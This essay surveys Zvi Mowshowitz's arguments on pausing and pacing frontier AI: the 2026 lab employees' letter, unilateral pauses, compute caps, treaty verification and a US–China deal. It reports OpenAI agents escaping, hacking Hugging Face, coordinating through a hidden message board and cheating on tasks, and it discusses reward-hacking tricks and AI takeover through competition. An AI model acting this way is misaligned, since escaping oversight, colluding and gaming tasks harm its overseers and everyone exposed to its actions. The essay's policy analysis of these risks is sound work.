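# Zvi Mowshowitz on pausing AI and international coordination

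## Who Mowshowitz is and why he thinks AI may have to be slowed

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence. He has a mathematics degree from Columbia University, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and was elected to its Hall of Fame, and later worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company. He turned to AI in early 2023 and has since published a long post on AI news nearly every week, along with separate essays on particular events and arguments. According to an online profile, YesPress' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, the newsletter had more than 163 weekly issues by April 2026 and over 33,000 subscribers, though the subscriber figure is rough. Much of a typical post consists of quotations from researchers, executives and opponents with his replies, so his view on a question like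 pausing AI is spread across many posts.

The companies he writes about most are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially every intellectual task. In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), Mowshowitz says that some jobs will still require a literal human and that a superintelligence need not be all-knowing or all-powerful, though an unaided person might not notice the difference. Superintelligence could arrive quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, making progress self-reinforcing. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. A pause stops frontier capability development for some period, while pacing means deliberately controlling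 its speed without necessarily stopping it.

### The argument for being able to slow down

Mowshowitz thinks AI may soon automate AI research. If that produces systems more capable than people, and people cannot collectively steer them, he argues that humans will not stay in control. He considers today's alignment methods inadequate for such systems. He therefore concludes that humanity needs some way to control how fast they arrive.

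Mowshowitz's view of automated research draws on what people inside the labs expect. In July 2026, 1,224 lab employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz told readers to believe at least that these employees expect a rapid acceleration and are terrified of it. A month later, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he reprinted with approval a forecast by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond. Hammond expects that once AI runs the whole research loop, a jump as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which used to take three to six months, will happen at least every 24 hours. Mowshowitz wrote that "humanity is probably toast" if things speed up like that.

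Lab employees are well placed to know how much of their own work AI already does, but less so to predict how far the acceleration will run, and Mowshowitz has been more cautious about dates than some of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away, by which he meant, in effect, a data center full of minds that each outdo a Nobel laureate. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 at under 10%. He disagreed with Amodei about what would happen next. Amodei asked what this "country of geniuses" might do to the world over some years. Mowshowitz answered that it would very obviously work on improving AI, and that the point of no return would pass before anyone had years of effects to study.

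Mowshowitz repeatedly points to competition as the reason humans would lose control to AI. His argument does not depend on an AI that hates people or sets out to kill them. He argues that those who rely more on very capable AI will outcompete those who rely on it less, so AIs will gradually gain control of decisions and resources, even if every step is voluntary. In his view, an AI would gain a growing share of the economy just by taking part in it. Power also helps with nearly any goal, so an AI has reason to seek it however many goals it has.

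Mowshowitz doubts the common argument that many AIs would hold one another in check, as people do. He thinks the human balance of power depends on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time, has limited capacity, ages, dies, and must rely on other people who may not cooperate. Copies of a single model have few of these limits and could coordinate almost perfectly. He made the point most bluntly in August 2026, addressing people who fear that any mechanism for steering AI would endanger a free society. He told them that even if humanity survived, their liberal order would be finished anyway in a world of superhuman AIs that "have not been meaningfully constrained and cannot be collectively steered".

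Mowshowitz considers it rather likely that a superintelligence would find physical technologies nobody has imagined, perhaps self-replicating nanomachines, but he has mostly stopped mentioning them because opponents use such claims to dismiss everything else. He compares the case to James Bond, who may or may not have a working gadget but certainly has a gun, which is enough. His argument therefore relies less on doubtful physics, but it still assumes that AI will surpass human competence across the board and that people will let it act widely in the world.

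Mowshowitz gives his fullest account of why he distrusts current alignment methods in his *Book Review* (September 2025) of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this account, developers grow a model rather than design it. They choose a training target that approximates what they want, and training produces a bundle of drives that happen to meet that target in the training environment. When circumstances change, the drives may no longer meet it. Humans, for example, evolved under selection for reproductive success, yet they love ice cream and use birth control. With a superintelligence, the method has to work the first time, because nobody gets to repair a failure afterwards. Mowshowitz also rejects the plan of having AI solve alignment, arguing that an AI good enough to do so would already be dangerous.

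The evolutionary comparison is good evidence that training can miss its target, but not of how badly today's methods miss. For that, he looks to the labs' practice. He became more alarmed after an OpenAI model hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* he also objects to the habit of removing whatever trick a model is caught using during training. He argues that a sufficiently advanced AI will find other tricks, so the method has to work even when tricks are available. He strongly endorsed a complaint by Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation that, as far as Shavit knew, about 20 out of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on alignment and control for self-improving systems.

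Mowshowitz concludes from this that people should be able to adjust the pace of AI development. Without preparation, he thinks, they will either wait too long or use whatever crude tool is available. In August 2026 he did not think a full pause was warranted, but he added that this could quickly change. A modest chance that AI research is about to accelerate out of control is enough to justify preparing to slow it, but actually slowing it requires a good deal more confidence.

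In September 2025, Mowshowitz put the probability of doom, meaning an existential catastrophe caused by AI, at 70%; YesPress gives 60–70%. Such estimates often leave unclear what counts as doom, over what period, and whether they are conditional on someone building superintelligence. Mowshowitz makes that condition explicit when he puts his view in words, saying that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, everyone probably dies.

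### Whether the real dispute is about capabilities

Many informed people do not accept this argument. Mowshowitz thinks sincere disagreements over AI policy usually result from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do.

*The Three AI Pills* sorts people by how much AI capability they take seriously ("pilled" is internet slang for having fully absorbed an idea). Someone who is AI pilled understands what existing systems can do. Someone who is AGI pilled, after "artificial general intelligence", expects AI to do much more, including most digital work. Someone who is ASI pilled, after "artificial superintelligence", expects AI to do approximately everything better than you within our natural lifetimes, as Mowshowitz does. He thinks the AGI-only view is wrong but reasonable, and that expecting less than AGI is unreasonable. He says the AGI-only view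 is marked by a belief that daily life will stay recognizable, as life in 1926 is from 2026. He finds that people who hold it usually assume intelligence peaks near the level of a smart human, or that being smarter than that adds little.

The sorting predicts what people will support. Mowshowitz argues that expecting AGI is reason enough to support measures with few drawbacks, such as more alignment research, better testing and the groundwork for pacing, but that only someone who expects superintelligence has grounds to accept measures with serious drawbacks. The sorting also explains some confusion over speed. By his account, opponents of pacing want AI to go fast by historical standards, and most supporters want it to go at least that fast. The supporters fear something enormously faster, which the opponents do not believe is coming.

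Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, is a good test of the theory because he and Mowshowitz agree on the immediate step. Ball signed the July letter, but he also believes that with "even moderate prudence" things will probably go extraordinarily well. He thinks moderate prudence across a whole advanced civilization is an immense force, and he points out that humanity has come through many transformations before. Mowshowitz replies that Ball is AGI pilled but not ASI pilled, meaning that he takes artificial general intelligence seriously but not superintelligence. If Ball is right about what AI will become, Mowshowitz thinks moderate prudence would leave humanity in a strong position, though he would still be less optimistic than Ball and doubts that the world is on track to manage even that much. If Ball is wrong, Mowshowitz thinks moderate prudence is unlikely to be enough and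 people will need "at least an extraordinary effort".

An exchange about railways shows how differently Ball and Mowshowitz picture a superpersuasive AI. Someone asked whether such an AI could get a high-speed line built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion and within ten years, using existing construction technology. Ball said no, and later explained that it did not seem realistic for an AI to reform California's environmental law and steer tens of billions of dollars through its government. Mowshowitz said it could if it were persuasive enough, but that it would incidentally take over at least the California government. Here at least they disagree about capabilities, since Ball was thinking of a very good adviser working inside the state's institutions and Mowshowitz of something those institutions could not contain.

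Other cases fit less well. Amodei expects powerful AI sooner than Mowshowitz does but asks for less, preferring interventions that are as "surgical" as possible. Mowshowitz can answer that Amodei's essay treats progress as if it mostly halted at the country of geniuses, which would make the dispute one about capabilities again. He can't give that answer to the OpenAI employee known as viemccoy, who signed the July letter and opposes stopping. Viemccoy expects superintelligence, looks forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences", and hopes to live well alongside them.

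Concentrated power is a harder problem for the theory. A mechanism that can slow every frontier lab puts some group of people in charge of it, and the more capable one expects AI to be, the more dangerous that group's position looks. A critic can therefore share Mowshowitz's forecast and still conclude that the controller is a worse risk than the race. Mowshowitz concedes that there are reasons to worry about this, and he lists clashes of values and doubts about coordination among the things people disagree on. He replies that having nobody in charge of AIs that outperform humans across the board will not produce a friendly order of humans either. He may be right, but that is an argument about institutions, and agreeing on timelines would not settle it. He also suspects many such critics of not accepting his premise, which is risky because if everyone who disagrees is assumed to have rejected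 the premise, no disagreement can count as evidence against the theory.

One reader of the essay suggested that intelligence might be like roundness, in that a thing can always get rounder but past a certain point it hardly matters. Another expected AI to become superhuman in mathematics and coding, where it can generate its own training data, and to stay slow almost everywhere else. Both objections are to the forecast, so they tend to support his claim about where disagreement lies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Three AI Pills* argued that taking superintelligence seriously should not commit anyone to a particular timeline. Two people may both expect it within their lifetimes, but if one expects it in three years and the other in thirty, they may want quite different things from governments now.

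### What he said about earlier calls to stop

Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky agree on most of what superintelligence would do, so their differences are another exception to Mowshowitz's theory. Those differences go back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

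Mowshowitz wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that spring that he was "positive about the letter". He expected the pause itself to do little, because labs could go on gathering data and refining their methods, and a GPT-5 trained six months later would be a better GPT-5. He also did not think the next generation of models was likely to threaten human survival. He valued the pause as a way to show that competitors could coordinate at all, so that they might do it again when it counted. He objected that the letter mixed worries about propaganda and lost jobs with the risk of extinction, and that requiring confidence that a system's effects would be positive came close to an undeclared ban. He would have asked instead for certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk. But he called a full halt a reasonable thing to want, "if not now then reasonably soon",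 and said he would be thrilled if the pause happened.

In his 2026 reply to Amodei, Mowshowitz called the pause letter "a mistake" and wrote that he had said so at the time. His 2023 post did criticize the letter, but its overall verdict was favorable.

Yudkowsky thought the letter was too weak. His article *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, published in *Time* on 29 March 2023, called for an international ban on large training runs, with force as a last resort against violators. Mowshowitz judged this the only sane proposal available to anyone who held Yudkowsky's beliefs. He was less certain of extinction than Yudkowsky and did not see a ban as the only path with a substantial chance of survival. He still strongly endorsed working to slow or stop very large training runs by international agreement, and thought a sane civilization would find a way to pause. He would have written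 the article differently, leaving out the lines that hostile readers were most likely to use against it.

Two and a half years later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the case for a global ban at book length. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, named Mowshowitz among the prominent bloggers who recommended the book, and described a temptation to embrace it just because it draws attention to AI risk. Mowshowitz had more reason than that to recommend it, since he accepted its central thesis with the word "probably" added. He did not accept its remedy, and told readers who wondered whether he was calling for a ban, "If and when I do, you will know." He wrote that the best solution would be for everyone to coordinate so that nobody tries to build superintelligence until humanity is much better placed to do it, and that a unilateral pause, by one lab or country alone, would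 not help at that time. He was not convinced that only a treaty banning frontier development could prevent extinction, but he would commit to building the ability to agree on and enforce one in case it proved necessary.

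## Preparing to slow down, slowing down and stopping

Since 2025, Mowshowitz had wanted to build the ability to stop AI development before anyone decided whether to use it. In July 2026, a version of that idea won more support inside the frontier labs than he had expected.

He distinguishes several measures that people often group together as "pausing AI". Preparation creates the legal and technical means to slow development but doesn't itself slow it. Pacing uses those means to slow development. A conditional halt stops one lab until it meets set safety requirements, without restricting the others. In a unilateral pause, a lab or country chooses to stop without an agreement that others will follow. In a general pause, everyone at the frontier stops. In the summer of 2026 he supported preparation and conditional halts, thought it too early to force a general slowdown or pause, and was growing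 less sure about unilateral pauses.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

More than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a seven-sentence statement. They said that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed, and that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. It is hard to predict how much that would speed up AI development, but the signatories see a real risk that development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", so society may need a way to buy time. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace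 the frontier" of automated AI research.

Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz noted one conspicuous absence, Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He also reprinted a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the names with LinkedIn's staff figures on 28 July and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the letter is good evidence of what some of the best-informed insiders fear, but not of what lab staff as a whole think.

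Mowshowitz called the letter the most important open letter in years and endorsed the full text. He agreed with the request and admired the drafting. The signatories asked for groundwork for a slowdown and left open whether anyone should slow down now. They used the word "pacing", which is milder than "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out how bad things could get. People could therefore sign without believing that a slowdown was due or that AI might kill everyone. Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about extinction, and Nate Soares was much harsher on that point, but Mowshowitz judged that a blunter letter would have lost signatures.

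The letter's wording also let people with quite different aims sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI envisages a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at the same company, thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Mowshowitz shared a comparison by Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, in which pausing is braking, while pacing is declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off. That September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though progress "will still seem fast". All of them can support preparing to slow down, but they would probably disagree once someone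 had to choose a rate of progress.

### Four answers from before the incident

In his post on the letter, Mowshowitz also wrote that before an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down for the sake of it. He thought the tools for doing so were poor and that it was too early.

Mowshowitz would have supported moving resources into alignment and safety. He thought the labs were underinvesting so badly that the shift would serve their own interests, because he expected it to bring wider adoption and more sales. He was fine with raw capabilities advancing a little more slowly as a result. A lab could in theory take this too far, but he did not expect any to. He also supported laying foundations for later coordination, which for him includes more transparency, governments with the expertise to act, and early work on cooperation between companies and between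 countries.

In his fourth answer, he said yes to better transparency, testing and safety protocols. A lab that cannot pass them would have to stop training frontier models and doing other capabilities work until it can.

The first and last answers are compatible, because a lab can avoid the halt by meeting the requirements. But if the requirements were so strict that no lab could meet them, the conditional halt would amount to a general pause. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about the 2023 pause letter. Given how little he trusts current alignment methods, perhaps no lab could pass even an honest test of whether it can control a much more capable model.

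### The Hugging Face incident

The trouble at OpenAI began well before the letter. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the first escapes of agents inside the company to May 2026. By their account, the agents soon reached the internet, became much more active there in June, and in July started hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the situation was much worse than the company had first implied. Yudkowsky and his coauthors describe swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access.

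These writers want a global ban, and that shapes how they tell the story, but the central facts in Mowshowitz's account are just as troubling. OpenAI spent months training models that shared what was in effect a message board, and noticed only after its models had attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. That is a failure of supervision as well as alignment, because a company that misses such a channel for months does not know what its training has been rewarding.

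*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety.

The incident first changed Mowshowitz's view of OpenAI. He wrote that the company might need to "halt and catch fire" to solve severe misalignment problems, and that Anthropic and the others should check whether they needed to do the same. His case for preparing did not change, but it became more urgent. By August he was saying that he would not be okay with working to resume capabilities development at OpenAI without assurances well beyond those it had given publicly. He did not object to OpenAI releasing finished models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, provided that it had never trained them while the message board was active.

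Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause AI development, citing their own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta each promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of danger without adequate safeguards. These promises require a pause at all three companies only if each has met its own condition, which Sanders asserted and the companies did not accept. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had invoked its critical threshold days earlier, for a model called Astra, and had locked the model down. He approved, but observed that the company had no interest in an extended pause and still meant to release Astra soon.

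### Whether one lab should stop alone

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the strongest challenge to Mowshowitz's August view that a full pause was not yet warranted. Irving argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab, whatever the other labs did.

Irving argues that a lab can have reason to stop even if its rivals continue, because the work has become dangerous enough to harm the lab that does it, and because one lab's stopping makes it easier and more respectable for the rest to stop. He therefore denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, the usual description of the race, in which each lab does better by continuing whatever its rivals do, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped. A simple inequality, which is not Irving's own, shows when stopping alone makes sense.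 Suppose that by stopping, a lab loses *c* in revenue and in influence over a race that continues without it, and lowers the probability of a catastrophe of size *L* by *d*. Stopping alone makes sense when *dL* is greater than *c*. Irving thinks recent events have made *d* large. He grants that this is not true by definition and depends on how dangerous the situation is.

Mowshowitz accepted the form of the argument, writing that at some point the need to stop outweighs the need to continue, even if both are real. He did not think that point had arrived, but he was "a lot less confident about this than I was two weeks ago". He and Irving therefore disagreed about how much danger there was, which a further incident could settle.

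He lists three basic objections to a pause: coordination is too hard, so a pause cannot happen; AI's potential is too great to delay; and AI has too little potential to be worth pausing. The last two contradict each other, but mostly different people make them. Irving's argument is relevant to the first, because if stopping alone is rational, nobody has to wait for an agreement. It does not address the second, which depends on how one weighs cures and growth against the risk of losing everything. The third is part of the dispute over capabilities.

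In the autumn the blogger Scott Alexander argued against unilateral stopping in an essay titled *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for the view that labs, their employees and even countries that take alignment seriously should stop whether or not anyone follows. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's Plan A is a global pause, which he supports but thinks unlikely. Plan C covers everything else, chiefly the hope that the more careful labs stay ahead, and he expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from it. He argues that if the careful labs stop and their safety-minded staff quit, Plan C is lost and everything depends on a pause that probably won't happen.

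Alexander doubts that *d* in the inequality is positive. Decker (2026) describes the mechanism in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Precautions such as heavier monitoring or delays require money and time, so only a lab with a lead can take them. If the leaders paused, the trailing labs would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes waiting look low-risk.

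Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and works with others to strengthen it over time. Staff keep their jobs and move to alignment and product work. If nobody else pauses, training resumes. Irving also disputes that a promise to stop if others stop is easier to ask of a company. Keeping such a promise requires acting on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing, which companies rarely do.

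The option to resume addresses much of Decker's worry, since a lab would risk only the part of its lead that the pause uses up. This helps less if the lab has almost no lead. It also makes the pause a weaker signal, because rivals who expect the lab to resume in two months can simply wait.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, has a different objection to Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that in practice it is the same plan as the openly nationalist case for racing. Both come down to the claim that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Events at OpenAI over the summer give this argument some support, because the lab that had lost track of its own models had also endorsed the pacing letter and employed many of the signatories.

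Mowshowitz sides mostly with Irving. He concedes that a global pause may well fail and that the world needs to do as well as it can without one. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most of the actions in dispute help both plans. He says an extreme campaign for unilateral stopping could damage Plan C, but he expects a reasonable one to help it on balance, though he admits that even the direction of the effect is unclear. He also argues that someone who is helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" not to stop.

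That burden seems to have shifted since August, when he did not yet think the danger justified stopping. A month later, he was no less critical of Anthropic, the most safety-minded lab. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Amodei's claim that Anthropic draws the industry into a "race to the top" on safety. He replies that Anthropic's top is "still woefully inadequate", and that the company could run that race from second place. These remarks suggest that by December he would have required less justification from someone proposing that a single lab stop, though neither calls for a general pause.

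Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland would stop first and build the machinery during the pause, which reverses the order Mowshowitz set out in July. Amodei, by contrast, still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

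### Three cases

Under Mowshowitz's July answer, a lab that fails its safety tests must stop frontier training and other capabilities work until it passes, while its rivals may continue. His August remarks imply that the lab could keep selling older models unaffected by the problem. This approach depends on tests that can find the problem, but Samuel Hammond, whose forecast Mowshowitz reprinted, points out that the evaluation group METR could not measure how long models can work on their own beyond 13 hours.

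A lab that passes every test while its automated research accelerates is a harder case, because it has failed nothing that would trigger a conditional halt. The pacing letter is about this situation. Mowshowitz's belief that humanity is "probably toast" under Hammond's daily leaps in capability suggests that he would want to slow all the leading labs together, though this is an inference. He has said that the time to do so may come soon, but not what rate of progress would call for it.

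In the last case, a lab discovers severe misalignment and its rivals keep going. Mowshowitz's view of OpenAI implies that the lab should stop and should not resume on the basis of a public statement. The rivals should check whether they have the same problem. He and Irving disagreed in August about whether the rivals should stop before they know, and his November post only suggests that he has moved closer to Irving's position.

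OpenAI soon faced something like a real case. In September it paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. By the standard Mowshowitz set in August, OpenAI was right to stop, and the question about the restart is what it could show outsiders after eleven days that it could not show before.

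### What pacing would mean in practice

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, objected in November 2026 that nobody has said what pacing means in practice. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly thinks that Amodei's proposals sound roughly right but "fall apart in the details". Amodei compares outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, but Karpf points out that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Even a sympathetic commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes has no idea how to measure the speed limit.

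Of the options that the AI Futures Project laid out, Mowshowitz is most interested in requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The speed of development would then depend on how fast a lab can justify its next step, and nobody would have to choose a number for it. He also likes the idea of a minimum share of computing power for alignment and safety, though he recognizes that labs would argue over what counts. Hammond suggests an industry body, narrowly exempt from antitrust law, that would pay for independent checks and enforce agreed delays.

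These are sketches, and none of them has a threshold or an enforcer that the labs have accepted, so Leicht's objection is largely correct as a description. It is less damaging to the letter, whose signatories asked for work on the tools because the tools do not exist. It does count against anyone who treats support for pacing as an existing policy. Mowshowitz himself opened his December post by asking what pacing the frontier means and which concrete steps it requires.

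A lab can also slow down with little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland and colleagues estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

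## Compute limits, treaties, verification and China

Mowshowitz's August 2026 post on pacing ranks one lab stopping alone as the weakest option. Coordination across the industry is much better, federal law could be better still, and international treaties are better than either. But the stronger measures may take years, and it isn't clear that there is enough time.

The order makes sense because each measure covers more companies than the last. A lab that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue. An industry agreement covers the companies that sign it, for as long as they choose to stay. A federal law also covers American companies that would never have signed, but only a treaty covers Chinese ones. A treaty is therefore the most useful measure, but it is also the one a government is least likely to have ready in an emergency. That is the main reason to begin diplomacy before anyone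 needs the treaty.

Mowshowitz draws the same lesson from Covid in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (July 2026). In January 2020, hardly anyone would have believed that governments would soon close most businesses, mandate vaccines and hand out trillions of dollars. He thinks better planning then would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have dismissed the planners as crazy or authoritarian. The comparison is imperfect because each government could respond to Covid on its own, whereas a treaty needs another government's agreement and a way to check its compliance, which are too hard to improvise in a panic.

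People with quite different aims also favor an early start. The research organization RAND wants the United States to secure a geopolitical advantage on the way to superintelligence, but Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND also recommends spending now on technology to verify potential agreements and on tracking computing power at home and abroad.

Buterin proposed a less demanding kind of preparation, in which people who disagree about AI would settle in advance on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Mowshowitz liked the idea in theory but asked who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, given how many supposed red lines people have already crossed.

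### How a compute cap works

Training a frontier model requires algorithms, data and an enormous amount of computation. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide. The computation takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can find the buildings and count the chips, so most proposals for limiting AI start with compute.

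A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24, operations (FLOP).

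*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses that figure as its limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training above 10^22. The limit is strict enough to rule out training runs like the one for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024. Meta said it trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly six times the compute the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

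The draft also puts any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under supervision. A cluster of that size running at 40% of peak speed would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the cap. Someone with a few chips in a basement could therefore do little damage alone, at least with today's methods.

The main weakness of a fixed cap is that those methods will improve. Samuel Hammond, in a forecast that Mowshowitz reprinted in August, expects algorithmic improvements to shrink models to "ultra-efficient sizes" at any given level of capability. He also says that most recent gains came from more post-training, the later stage in which a model practices tasks, and that labs did this on older clusters. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap would achieve after two years what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The Institute's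 draft therefore restricts dangerous research as well as computation. This addresses the weakness in principle, but limits on research are far harder to verify than limits on computation, which inspectors can check by counting chips.

Mowshowitz has favored an international limit on very large training runs since 2023. Control over compute is central to Plan A, but he names no FLOP threshold in his post on the plan. He defends the principle there that governments can restrict chips and computation without becoming tyrannies.

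### The deal in Plan A

The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that one purpose was to set a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's alternative plan for AI would lead to an outcome at least as good.

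The lettered plans in Alexander's dispute with Irving come from this work. Plan A is a coordinated slowdown through a deal with China. Under Plan B the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time, under Plan C it uses up its lead to work on safety, and under Plan D it races. Plan S is a complete shutdown, as in the Institute's draft treaty. Thomas Larsen, replying to a critic, said that Plan A involves scaling quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and only then pausing while the world adapts, which is less of a pause than many critics assumed.

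Under the deal, the two countries take joint control of existing and new chips. Each knows where the other's large concentrations of chips are, and inspectors audit every data center. Labs share their research openly, so each government can see what its rival is learning as well as what it is running. The plan also calls for monitoring how people use the most capable legal models, which would make it hard for a secret project to use them for AI research. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander describes the aim as a "trustless" deal, in which neither side could defect even if it wanted to.

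During a slowdown, chips would keep accumulating while the deal restrained their use, so whoever broke the deal could leap ahead. The plan would deter this through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which any of a few parties could knock out computing capacity worldwide. A government would therefore have little to gain by breaking the deal.

The authors' own estimates don't fully support the word "trustless." In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, someone writing on their behalf estimated a roughly 10% chance that a covert project would produce AI at the level of top experts before 2040 without being detected. Even with competent smuggling, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading labs had before the deal. The same person put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by 2040 at about 50%, which suggests that politics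 is a bigger risk to the deal than failed verification.

Mowshowitz wrote that he was "not endorsing Plan A". He wanted people to take its details seriously and work on its problems, and he would prefer a slower path if one were achievable. He thought it would be a huge mistake to do anything so disruptive if superintelligence were not coming before 2050, and he said the plan has real downsides even if it is.

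Nate Soares thinks Plan A lets AI development go too far before stopping it. He expects people working on alignment with the help of AIs to converge on wrong answers, and he values Plan A mostly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. A LessWrong commenter, Mitchell Porter, similarly argued that nobody can keep control of millions of brilliant agents, however tight the regulation. Plan A allows development to continue on the expectation that a complete shutdown would be unstable because it offers too little to the people who have to maintain it. Mowshowitz called the case for a full pause a strong objection and left it open. He has good reason to leave it open, because he expects AIs to take over by outcompeting people, and a decade of expert-level AI would give them plenty of time to do so unless the agreement keeps people in charge.

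The technology investor and writer Ramez Naam criticized the plan from the opposite direction. He accepted that it was meant to be anti-authoritarian but thought its restrictions violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. Mowshowitz replied that free countries already impose comparable burdens through income tax, drug laws and medical licensing. He also accused Naam of comparing the plan with an imaginary world in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. Mowshowitz's examples show that inspecting data centers need not lead to dictatorship. They are less reassuring about a future in which AI does most of the work, because whoever controls compute would then control far more than a tax office does. Buterin thought the plan had made some progress on this problem, since a switch that stops everyone is less dangerous than one whose owners can exempt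 themselves.

### Whether there is a bargain to verify

The commentator Dave Friedman objects that verification does not settle the bargaining over relative power. Inspectors can tell each government whether the other is complying, but they can't decide who should be ahead during the agreement or what happens when one side concludes that it deserves more.

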